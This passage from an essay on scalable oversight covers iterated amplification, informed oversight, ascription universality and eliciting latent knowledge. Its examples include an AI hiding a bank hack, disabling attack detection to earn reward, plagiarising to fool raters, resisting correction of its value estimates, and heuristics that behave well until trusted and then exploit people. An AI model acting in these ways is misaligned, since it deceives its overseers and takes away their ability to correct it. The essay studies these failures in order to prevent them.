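| What she sees | A few words or pixels; she passes on the rest unread | The whole task and the answers to her subquestions |
| What she can draw on | Explicit rules, and intuitions that need almost no context | Her tacit knowledge as well |
| What others can check in advance | In principle, every answer she could give | A sample of her answers |
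| Main danger | She is too literal, or can't do the job | Something corrupts her, or nobody notices a bad intuition |

A low-bandwidth overseer has a finite set of possible inputs, so developers could record her answer to each one and replace her with the resulting lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a team of lookup tables could do a job should also doubt that a team of low-bandwidth overseers could. In this version of the scheme, people would have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the model would learn that reasoning. He also warns against double counting, where someone finds the scheme plausible because they imagine sensible people reading whole tasks, then becomes more confident because Christiano is optimistic, even though Christiano's optimism was mainly about the version with tiny pieces.

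### The dilemma

Dai's objection and Christiano's reasons for small pieces combine into an argument with five premises:

1. Some human skills work only when the person sees the whole task.
2. If the pieces are small enough to be safe, the overseer never sees the whole task and can't use these skills.
3. If the pieces are large enough for her to use them, something in a piece may corrupt her, and nobody can check her intuitive judgments step by step.
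4. Learning the skills from outside sources forces the same choice between small and large pieces.
5. No size in between is both safe and large enough.

If all five are true, iterated amplification must either do without these intuitions or accept them without checking. Dai was mostly concerned with corruption, but unchecked judgment is the more ordinary danger. The bakery's lawyer accepted "heavy but bearable" because she had no time to check it, not because anyone attacked her.

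Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, since translation seems to be a clear case of it. The others are less secure.

### Rebuilding translation from meanings

Christiano thought that explicit reasoning could replace more of the lost skill than people expect. He had played a game in which someone named a task that seemed impossible to break down and he tried to break it down, and he found it very hard to get stuck. He suggested translating French text into a representation of its meaning, then translating that into English. To find the meaning of a phrase, the overseer asks whether it is likely to be an idiom, how its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts, and where similar constructions appear in a database. She then asks whether each candidate meaning fits those examples, which leads to still smaller questions. The meanings can be long, nested structures, but she can refer to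 them by label without opening them.

Dai asked Christiano to try a sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". This could mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the class had some undisciplined children and they tended to be restless. Christiano's procedure tries every way of cutting the sentence in two, lists the plausible meanings of each half, and then rates how plausible each combination is. It finds the first reading from the grammar. A fluent reader may notice the second without trying, but Christiano thought the system would probably have to search a very large body of text for this usage, or look for nearby meanings that a speaker might have confused with the literal one.

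He also acknowledged that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow. Dai's full sentence has twenty words, and there are about 1.8 billion ways to keep dividing it in two until only single words remain. But it contains only 210 different stretches of consecutive words, so a system that reused its answers would have far less to do. Distillation is also supposed to replace slow procedures with fast ones.

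A harder problem is that the procedure constantly requires someone to judge how plausible a meaning is, and whether a speaker would really have wanted to say such a thing. The translator used to make that judgment while reading the sentence. Now a person makes it from a few words, or the system makes it by counting examples in a database. The process still relies on intuitions, or on statistical regularities nobody can explain, but there are many more of them, and each is based on less context.

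Dai wondered why the process would need a person at all. He said that someone who follows instructions like these is a "human transistor", and that developers could write the algorithm for a computer instead. Christiano gave two reasons for keeping the scheme. The more important one was that an algorithm might work but be hopelessly slow, and amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete. The other was that a person can do much more with a small input than a handwritten rule can.

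Dai also pointed out that a model would have to learn linguistics before it could translate this way. In 2018, models could learn to translate from pairs of sentences but could not learn to apply linguistics. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on iterated amplification. The restriction matters much less now, because current language models can both translate and explain grammar and idioms.

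Mistakes in the linguistics would be more serious, because if the whole field were wrong about a concept, every copy of the overseer would make the same mistake. Another participant in the discussion agreed that asking again with different random choices would not fix this. Feedback on the finished translation might, but then someone would have to trace the failure to one step in a very large tree.

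### Learning the skill from outside

Dai had two objections to relearning French from outside sources. First, the impoverished overseers would do little more than carry out literal instructions, so it wasn't clear what advantage they had over ordinary machine learning. Second, if the system learned from human experts, it would face the same dilemma as before, because large inputs might corrupt the experts and small ones might fail to draw out what they know.

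The second objection is weaker for skills that people have already recorded. A system running today cannot have corrupted a translator who finished her book ten years ago, and her work shows how she handled whole sentences, so the fourth premise is probably false for translation. The objection is stronger when a skill has left few records. For example, finding out what a particular user would consider helpful requires asking living people about whole situations.

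Developers now generally start with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Christiano's plan anticipated something like this. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes starting the loop with a question-answering system trained on all of Wikipedia, but restricted so that it is too limited to do anything dangerous that the overseer couldn't recognise. But a model like this will have learned a feel for language from its training. The overseer may see only ten words at a time, yet when she asks X what a phrase means, its answer draws on patterns learned from whole documents.

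Breaking tasks into small pieces therefore limits the human's intuition but not the model's. This may not matter much for translation, because developers can compare X's answers with published translations. They would have far less to compare with if they asked X whether a clause was fair.

### How safe are small pieces, and how unsafe are large ones?

The team can go wrong even if no individual ever sees an attack. Christiano gives the example of an overseer who asks "What does the user want?" and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but together they produce a system that optimizes for an approximation of what the user wants, and that system could have reason to stop the user from correcting the approximation. In the comments on Dai's post, Christiano recommended asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, because the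 system can then still learn more about them. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to stay corrigible. So even when the questions are small, someone still needs good judgment about which ones to ask.

Small pieces can help prevent laundering because, if there are only 10⁸ possible inputs, a second person could review every answer in the lookup table. At thirty seconds each, this would take about 400 working years, which is expensive but within the means of a large company. A reviewed answer is no longer an unverified intuition, even if neither person can explain it, although both may make the same mistake. Nobody could review every answer for the lawyer, because there is no limit to the clauses she might have to read.

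However, developers may not get a set of answers they understand. Christiano thought that if amplification worked, there was about a 50 per cent chance it would use an explicit core of reasoning that people understood, and a 50 per cent chance it would use a messy one learned from humans.

Large pieces still allow some kinds of checking. Nobody can follow a whole-task intuition step by step, but people can compare it with outcomes when there are any, as blood tests made possible for the neonatal nurses' intuitions. The third premise is therefore strongest for judgments whose outcomes arrive late or never. On corruption, Saunders reports that Christiano thought training the finished model to behave well in the worst cases might make it safe even if its overseer wasn't. Saunders himself suggests that high-bandwidth oversight could serve for limited tasks and a limited time, while researchers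 prepare something better.

A game that Christiano describes suggests that not everyone in the process has to see pieces of the same size, contrary to the fifth premise. In the game, which was inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, two debaters try to convince a judge about what is in an image. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then support this with a simpler claim about two lines that meet at an angle. If the debaters still disagree when they get down to a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and he took this as fairly strong evidence that amplification could classify images.

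Three rounds is very little evidence, and only the judge was restricted to small pieces. The debaters had seen the whole image and used ordinary eyesight to decide which claims to make. The game suggests that a person who sees almost nothing can sometimes check an intuition that someone else had by seeing everything. That may be more useful than Christiano's conclusion, because it would let the process use whole-task intuition without simply trusting it. But the check works for a cat because the judge can settle the claims by looking at pixels. Someone could likewise check the claim that the exit fee is bearable against the bakery's accounts. It is hard to say what would settle the claim that the clause is unfair.

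### Taste that passes through many assistants

Dai worried about what the overseer loses when she sees too little of the task. Even if she starts with a good view of it, her judgment reaches the final decision through many assistants, and Alex Zhu worried about what happens to that judgment along the way.

Zhu's argument in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies* starts from the need for an assistant to recognise important decisions. He calls an assistant "high-impact calibrated" if, whenever its user would consider an action high-impact, it classifies the action that way with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Such an assistant can identify when to check with the user. Zhu argues that to classify new cases as the user would, it needs to share the concepts the user thinks with, which he compares to sharing the user's taste.

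Zhu gave two everyday examples in the discussion of Dai's post. In the first, the founders of a technology company want a new chief executive who is brilliant, technical and also "a hippie at heart", and it is very hard to explain that last requirement to someone with a conventional business background. In the second, a socially awkward friend brings slips of paper with clever replies to a date. You can persuade him to stop, but it is much harder to explain what was wrong so that he avoids every similar mistake in future. Zhu expected an overseer's tacit understanding to be badly distorted if it had to pass through many well-meaning assistants like this friend.

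Christiano agreed that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but he denied that an AI system needs human representations (the concepts people think with) to be safe. He thought it would probably generalise differently from a person but could still avoid actively working against its users. In an earlier exchange, Dai had imagined an AI system that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable system could easily avoid. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the system hid the hack because it knew the user would object.

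They therefore disagree mainly about how often a well-meaning system would cause a disaster by mistake. Zhu thought this would happen by default on sufficiently open-ended tasks, while Christiano thought it would be quite rare. Christiano also argued that recognising a big decision takes much less skill than making it well. A system might need great sophistication to know which permanent agreements are good, but it needs little taste to notice that a permanent agreement is serious.

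That seems right for the lease. An assistant with no sense of fairness can still see that signing forty pages is a serious commitment and ask the owner first. But the owner then has to decide, and will want the lawyer's opinion. Christiano's reply protects against some disasters, but it doesn't preserve the lawyer's skill.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* accepts that if one assistant delegates to another, and so on for a hundred layers, the last assistant would by default have an extremely distorted idea of what the user cares about. It proposes training each model to be very cautious and to ask its overseer whenever it is uncertain what people would approve of. This would often help, but Dai's literal-minded overseer is a difficult case because she doesn't notice the ambiguity, so she doesn't know there is anything to ask.

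### What happened when people tried it

Most experiments on decomposition have used pieces much larger than ten words. Saunders observes that if breaking up tasks fails with a high-bandwidth overseer, it will also fail with a low-bandwidth one. Failures in these experiments are therefore evidence against both versions of the scheme, but successes are much weaker evidence for the version with tiny pieces than for the one with larger pieces.

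Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, tested whether people could judge arguments in pieces. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders and his colleagues wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Together their answers exposed some of the invalid arguments, because an argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about whether particular steps were valid, and the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Errors also accumulate quickly across steps. If people judged each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would get all five steps right only 59 per cent of the time.

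OpenAI tried a larger task in 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Jeff Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the book. People could rate each small summary without having read the book. The researchers then had people read forty popular books published in 2020 and score the final summaries out of seven. The best model matched the quality of a typical human summary for about 5 per cent of the books.

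The summaries by Wu and colleagues' model covered many of the important events but often read like a list of them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also note that a detail in a mystery novel may matter only much later, so whoever summarises the early section has no reason to keep it. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so developers no longer need to split one up to get a summary. But an overseer who sees a task in sections could still make the same mistakes.

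Breaking a task into very small pieces can work extremely well when each step follows a rule. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model chose a single move, and the system repeated the call until one answer had a clear lead in votes. It completed the puzzle without a mistake. But the researchers had given the model a strategy that determined every move, so no step needed intuition. Voting also works best when errors are random, because if most calls make the same mistake, that mistake wins the vote.

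The kind of judgment Dai had in mind is closer to detecting deception, the task on which delegation failed completely in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Losing this skill would be worrying because the overseer in iterated amplification is supposed to notice when the model she is training has started to deceive her.

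## Can an overseer vouch for an intuition it cannot explain?

An overseer can discourage deception only if she recognises it. Suppose developers train a model to write original short stories, and it copies one from an obscure novel in its training data. The overseer has never read the novel, so she rates the story highly, and training makes further copying more likely. She may be a far better judge of fiction than the model, but she lacks one fact that is somewhere in the model's network and affects what it produces. Christiano used plagiarism as an early example of the problem of informed oversight.

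Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A, which produces an output y. B gives y a reward B(y), and U(y) is how good y really is by B's standards. Suppose B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict which way the estimate will be wrong. Then, from A's perspective, maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing U. Plagiarism breaks this condition, because A can predict that B will rate a copied story too highly.

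Christiano also gave a higher-stakes example, in which someone rewards an AI system whenever her computers appear free of attacks, and the system learns to disable whatever would reveal an attack. She could watch every bit it sends and still learn almost nothing, because she can't tell what the bits will do.

Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to anything she didn't understand, or ask the model for an explanation. Christiano replied that some actions work because of regularities that are very hard to discover, and that people may rely heavily on such regularities. Amplification might eventually explain one of these actions, but by then the model would be proposing others even harder to follow. Asking for explanations may also fail because the overseer needs to hear what is wrong with an action, and the model may have learned this from patterns in its data that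 are too complicated for a short explanation to convey.

The bakery's lawyer has the same problem with X's verdicts. If she rejects every verdict she can't explain, she loses the skill that training was supposed to preserve, but to accept them she needs some other reason to trust them.

### Knowing everything the model knows

One solution would be an overseer who knows everything the model knows. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define this property, which he called "ascription universality". He chose the awkward name partly to signal that the definition was preliminary.

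The definition compares a question-answering system A, such as a lawyer working with copies of a model, with another computation C, such as a trained network. We can find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, or may answer them dishonestly, so we have to ascribe beliefs to it. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, we might say it believes that 113,327 is prime. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves how much it values a pawn. Christiano allows any "reasonable" way of ascribing beliefs, meaning roughly that the ascription mustn't itself do the difficult computation. He acknowledges that this is the vaguest part of the definition.

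Next, he defines what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another. Let 𝔼 be the expectations of some observer, such as a developer deciding whether to trust the system, and let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be two other sets of expectations. From the observer's viewpoint, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity Z and every "nice" property Φ,

𝔼[Z | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[Z] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Φ stands for anything the observer might learn about the two sets of expectations. A property is "nice" if it is simple to define and, roughly, if a finite number of approximate readings could establish it.

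For example, let Z be 1 if the bakery can afford the exit fee and 0 if it can't. The lawyer's team puts the chance at 0.3, while the beliefs we ascribe to the network put it at 0.7. If the team dominates the network, an observer who hears both numbers will also put the chance at 0.3. If hearing the network's number would move her even to 0.4, she must think the network has information that the team hasn't used.

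The rest of the definition follows from this:

- A **epistemically dominates** C if A's stated beliefs dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.
- A family of systems A[C], with a system for each computation C, is **ascription universal** if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C.

The definition uses a family because no single system could outdo every possible computation. Christiano wanted each A[C] to need only slightly more computing power than C. For example, a version of HCH with a budget of kn might dominate one with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. In the practical version, A can also examine C, for instance by sharing C's weights and activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs).

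A universal overseer would solve the problem of informed oversight. Suppose she rewards each action according to how good she expects it to be, and the model chooses action a₁ over a₂ because a₁ gets a higher reward. Then she expects a₁ to be better, and we should too, since we trust her beliefs over the model's. If the model's choice depends on a trick, she already knows about the trick and has lowered the reward.

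Under this definition, it matters where an answer comes from. Christiano notes that two computations can give identical answers, one by working them out and the other because someone wrote them in as guesses. The observer may trust the first but not the second. So even if X's verdicts happen to match a careful lawyer's, that doesn't give anyone a reason to rely on them.

The definition also depends heavily on who the observer is, because A has to know everything she knows. Dai pointed out that if she privately thinks of a random number, A fails unless it knows the number. Low-bandwidth overseers, who see only a few words at a time, have a similar problem. They lose any knowledge that a person can use only on larger inputs, so their team can't be universal from the viewpoint of someone who still has it. Christiano suggested judging the team from a similarly impoverished viewpoint, but admitted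 that this risks begging the question. We can't easily tell whether a viewpoint without the translator's skill is good enough unless we already know how much the skill matters.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Soon after Christiano published the definition, Alex Zhu raised a difficult case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes of insight that he credited to his family goddess. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of the results.

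Zhu quotes a story in which Ramanujan is given a puzzle. A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1 to n, and the house numbers before house x have the same sum as those after it. The task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

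The answer for this street is easy to check. If n is 288 and x is 204, the house numbers on each side add up to 20,706. A mathematician can also explain afterwards why a continued fraction works. The puzzle requires that

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

so (2n + 1)/2x must be very close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 gives a series of increasingly good approximations, including 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, and these correspond to streets of 8, 49 and 288 houses. But nothing in this explanation would help someone have the idea in the first place.

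Zhu agreed that explicit step-by-step reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results. He doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them, since he knew of no later mathematician who thought as Ramanujan did. If HCH is universal, it should be able to dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons like Ramanujan, and Zhu took this to mean that HCH would have to reproduce the insight.

Christiano replied that it wouldn't. A universal reasoner may use an intuition because it works, and "has this process been right before?" is a good subquestion. Proofs of Ramanujan's earlier claims are a good reason to take the next one seriously, even if nobody knows how he arrived at it. The proofs are a much better check than Roxanne had for her fuel gauge, because they don't depend on his intuition being right.

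The reasoner needs to do more when the same intuition leads to other claims that nobody can check. Suppose an AI theorem-prover has an excellent record and also ranks unsolved problems by how much they will matter in fifty years. Let T be the hypothesis that its judgments are generally true, and K the hypothesis that they are true only where people can check them. Both predict a perfect record on the theorems, so the record can't help us choose between them:

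P(T | record) / P(K | record) = P(T) / P(K)

T seems more plausible at the start because it is simpler, and Christiano thought the overseer could rely on that. Dai worried that K might still end up with a probability of almost 50 per cent, which would be unsafe in a scheme that has to make many such bets. Christiano questioned that figure and argued that K probably wouldn't be catastrophic unless the process was pursuing a goal, such as telling the truth until people trusted it and then taking advantage of them. Even so, if a system relies on thirty heuristics and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being treacherous, the chance that at least one is treacherous is about 26 per cent.

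### Is understanding a model too expensive?

Dai's first guess was that HCH would have to work out why the theorem-prover's methods succeeded and then reason in the same way. He thought this could take far more computation than running the prover. The overseer might have to untangle convoluted algorithms, and might even need a new theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. The number of steps she needed could grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the original computation. Even if it grew only quadratically, a prover that took 10¹² steps would need an overseer who took about 10²⁴. With Christiano's constant factor k set to ten, she would need 10¹³.

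Dai also worried that even if the overseer understood everything the network was doing, the scheme might be unable to compete with developers who were willing to train networks they didn't understand. Training usually changes a network through many small adjustments. An overseer who understood everything would in effect be making those adjustments by hand, and there are probably better ways to program.

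One commenter replied that the overseer could reject whatever she couldn't understand within a fixed budget. She would then know what she had accepted, although she might have to reject an artificial Ramanujan.

Dai wondered whether the overseer needed only enough understanding to rule out harmful reasoning, which might be much easier than understanding everything. Christiano answered that the overseer has to know what facts the model has learned, whether or not they relate to harm, but that this still requires less than a full understanding of how the model works. His example was linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the data. Running a regression is much easier than designing the same model by hand, yet he thought the resulting model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

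Some more complicated models may also be manageable. Christiano imagines a program that deduces its predictions from rules, one of which is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. If the overseer can see the program's training data, she can follow its deductions and check how well the rules explain what happened, which gives her the same evidence for the rules as the developers. This works because she can understand a rule about Bob once someone has found it. It is less clear that she could understand what a large network has learned about ten thousand leases.

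### Heuristics that just work

Christiano conceded that some useful heuristics may have no structure that anyone can find. In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he imagined a black box containing a random circuit of twenty logic gates. Someone who can see only its inputs and outputs will eventually have to guess what the circuit does and test the guess, and no clever idea about alignment would remove the need for this.

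Dai gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule, which a network can learn to do from measurements. An overseer who tried to break the task into steps might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, which would probably be much harder for a model to learn than the prediction itself. If she didn't know quantum mechanics, the process would first have to invent it. Christiano replied that the process could use whatever structure let an ordinary network make the prediction, even if that structure was opaque. But someone would then need a safety argument about a "heuristic without internal structure that happens to work".

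Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't simply train a separate network on the measurements, examine it as well as she could, and use it as a tool. Christiano agreed that the final scheme probably wouldn't handle opaque heuristics in two different places, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the work. The advantage of Dai's suggestion is that the lawyer would know she was consulting a network trained on measurements, and could look up how accurate it had been.

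The hardest cases are heuristics that seem to contain further beliefs. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano imagines a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. It chooses the numbers that maximize a particular mathematical quantity, subject to certain constraints, and reads its forecast from one corner of the table. If the forecasts are good, an overseer can learn to trust that corner. But the other entries may also contain information about the world, and she has to work out what they refer to and whether to believe them.

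Christiano hoped that a careful reasoner could find an interpretation that explained both why the table satisfies its constraints and why its forecasts succeed. He called this speculative, and he didn't expect every good way of reasoning to have a clean argument for it. He was fairly optimistic about AI systems that use reasoning to design other systems, since an overseer who understands the designer can understand why the designer trusts its design. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

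### What a safety argument would have to show

If nobody can say why a heuristic works, an argument for relying on it has to start from its track record, established by a check that doesn't depend on the heuristic. Laboratory measurements provide such a check for the molecule, but the lawyer's approval doesn't provide one for "heavy but bearable", because she was the one who accepted the guess.

The record also has to cover the kinds of cases the heuristic will face. Testing can sometimes cover every possible case. If each of Christiano's twenty gates has two inputs and the circuit has one output, that output can depend on at most 21 inputs. A computer could easily try all of the roughly two million combinations, and then nobody would need an explanation. But nobody can test every lease. Even the molecule predictor might do well on small organic compounds and fail on metals, and without an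 explanation it is hard to predict where it will stop working.

Next, someone has to show that the heuristic isn't pursuing a goal of its own. Christiano saw this as the main obstacle, because a process that chooses its outputs for their consequences might behave well during testing and badly afterward. He argued that such a process must have some internal structure, so a heuristic with no structure can't be treacherous in this way. That seems plausible, but overseers can only show that they haven't found any structure, and their tools may be too poor to detect it.

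Hubinger also pointed out that a search for ways to betray the overseer could take place during training, with the network storing only the results, much like a lookup table. An overseer who inspected the finished network would find no search, because it would already be over. He concluded that the overseer has to understand the whole training process. For a model distilled many times, that would include the earlier rounds.

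A heuristic without goals can still be wrong, so the argument for trusting it also has to limit how people use its output. A chemist who uses a predicted melting point to choose her next experiment will soon find out if the prediction was bad. But if a later model learns the same prediction and uses it to answer thousands of other questions, nobody may ever compare it with a measurement, and the argument no longer applies even though the heuristic hasn't changed.

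### Checking the answer instead of its source

An overseer doesn't need to vouch for an intuition if people can fully check the answer it produces. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with the company's model, Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

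The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading one line a second without stopping would take more than six months. Yet according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and trust the program that checks the steps. Both take far less work than understanding the proof, and neither depends on how Claude came up with it. If Claude had guessed every line at random, the proof would be just as valid. Christiano made a similar point in *Towards formalizing universality*. If he wrote a program that searched for proofs and kept only those that passed a proof checker, he would trust its results because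 of the checker and wouldn't need to rely on the program's track record.

We learn much less about Claude from the same check. It is some evidence that Claude has good mathematical intuition, but it doesn't verify Claude's opinion about which conjecture to try next. To vouch for that opinion, someone would need to know how often such opinions had turned out well, or understand where they came from. People can easily confuse checking Claude's work with vouching for its opinions, so they may give a model that has proved the Riemann hypothesis the benefit of the doubt on questions unrelated to prime numbers.

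Judgments about which research is promising are especially hard to check. Colleagues can repeat each experiment, but the value of a line of research may take decades to emerge, and nobody learns what the neglected alternatives would have produced. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that even correct pieces of research could lead to an overconfident conclusion about whether an AI system is safe. Someone has to judge how much evidence the pieces provide together, which no proof checker can do. The paper also expects AI agents' mistakes to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because training removes the others.

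Strategic decisions do have outcomes, but usually only one each. If the bakery signs the lease and fails three years later, the lawyer won't know whether it would have survived in another building. Ethical judgments may have no outcome. So often the best an overseer can do is have the factual parts checked, such as the lease's exit fee, and rely on intuition only for the rest.

### Asking the model what it knows

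Universality requires the overseer's team to work out independently what the model knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) instead asked how developers could train a model to report what it knows.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. A predictor in the system takes a possible plan and predicts what the security camera will show if the system carries it out. The system looks for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, could look excellent. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still there and trust its answer, they would reject the plan.

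So the developers add a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. They train it on simple situations, in which people know what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. The difficulty is that two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A **direct translator** converts what the predictor knows into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports its location.
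- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and says that.

In the simple situations, the simulator and the translator give the same answers, so training doesn't favor the translator. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the developers most need an honest answer. And if a person mislabels a training video, the simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't, so training favors the simulator.

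When developers distil the lawyer's verdicts by imitation, they are training a human simulator. X's network might contain good evidence, learned from thousands of business documents, that bakeries of this size usually close after paying such a fee. But if the lawyer would have accepted "heavy but bearable", X has to ignore this evidence to match her verdict. Training could therefore preserve her intuition, and her mistake, in a model that had the information to correct it.

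Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work in the worst case, meaning that they could find no plausible counterexample to it. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. Researchers have since learned a good deal about what they can read from a network, but they have not found such a method.

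Much of this work uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes could generalize reasonably well with limited supervision. Probes can also detect some kinds of deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier result with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In a role-playing test, the probe caught about 87 per cent of deceptive answers at a threshold that would wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary ones.

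The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which answers were deceptive. The paper's main subject, Chinese models that withhold politically sensitive facts, is a more natural test because nobody built the models for the experiment. But people also know the facts these models withhold. An overseer in a later round of amplification would want to use a probe on questions she couldn't answer herself.

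*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing probes give neither accurate labels nor reliable confidence estimates when measured against the model's own knowledge. Researchers usually train probes on labels that reflect what people know, which may not match what the model knows. Many probes also assume that the model treats every statement as either true or false, although it may have too little information to classify some of them. Such a probe could easily give a confident answer when the model doesn't know.

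A simpler form of the ambiguity between the translator and the simulator has also appeared in experiments. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes that fail even though a linear probe could still read the truth from the activations. The probes were fitted on cases where the model complied with its instructions. In those cases, nothing distinguished the true answer from the prescribed one, so a probe could learn to follow either.

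*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes two ways other researchers have tried to do without reliable human labels. The first, which is close to the SmartVault strategy, is to train a model on tasks that people can verify in the hope that it will improve on harder ones. The second uses no true labels and may, for example, look for a direction in the activations that separates statements from their contradictions. One of the paper's challenges is that truth may not be the most prominent feature such a method can find. A direction that tracked what most people believe, for instance, would closely match truth wherever most people were right.

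Even a perfect direct translator would help with only part of the lawyer's judgment. The SmartVault questions are about plain facts, such as where a diamond is, and Christiano and colleagues chose them partly because they aren't philosophically difficult. If X's network contained evidence that the bakery couldn't survive the exit fee, the translator could report it to her. But if she asked whether the clause was fair, the network might contain nothing to translate except a prediction of what she would say.

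## What does a model trained on human judgments copy, the skill or the errors?

A prediction of what the lawyer would say can be more accurate than what she actually says. Suppose a judge scores clauses for fairness, and every clause has a true score. Her rating is

rating = truth + 0.5 + noise

The 0.5 is her constant bias toward scoring slightly too generously. The noise is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. It covers anything that would make her score the same clause differently on another day, such as tiredness or the clause she read just before. Her mean squared error, the average squared gap between her rating and the truth, is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25.

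Developers now fit a model, the student, to many thousands of her ratings. Nothing in a clause predicts the noise in her rating, so the student does best by predicting her average rating for that clause, which is truth + 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, a fifth of hers, and all of it comes from her bias, which the student has copied in full.

More ratings from the same judge won't help, because they only bring the student closer to truth + 0.5. More judges will help if their biases differ. With ten judges whose biases are independent and typically about 0.5 in size, the squared bias of their average falls from 0.25 to about 0.025. But ten judges who trained at the same firm may all be too generous, and averaging their ratings won't remove a bias they share.

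Developers who have only her ratings to test against will also pick the wrong model. The biased student differs from her ratings only by the noise, so its mean squared error against them is 1. A perfectly accurate model would score worse, at 1.25, because it would differ from her ratings by the bias as well as the noise.

### Formulas that beat the expert

Psychologists have studied this effect for decades under the name judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the circular reasoning about Roxanne's fuel gauge. They ask someone to make a long series of predictions, fit a simple formula to them, and then compare the person's and the formula's predictions with what happened. The formula is usually more accurate, even though it was fitted only to the person's predictions and not to any outcomes. Lewis Goldberg in 1970 and Colin Camerer in 1981 wrote two of the standard papers on it.

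In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled half a century of this research from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, people's judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, and formulas fitted to those judgments had an estimated correlation of 0.64. The version published in 2008 uses a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) concluded that earlier reviews had underestimated how well the formulas do, and that the formulas beat both experts and novices.

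The explanation comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed. Imagine a loan officer who predicts whether applicants will repay. She has some cues, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to her predictions and another to the actual repayments. Her accuracy then splits into parts:

rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

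- rₐ is her achievement, the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcomes.
- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict her, which is a measure of her consistency.
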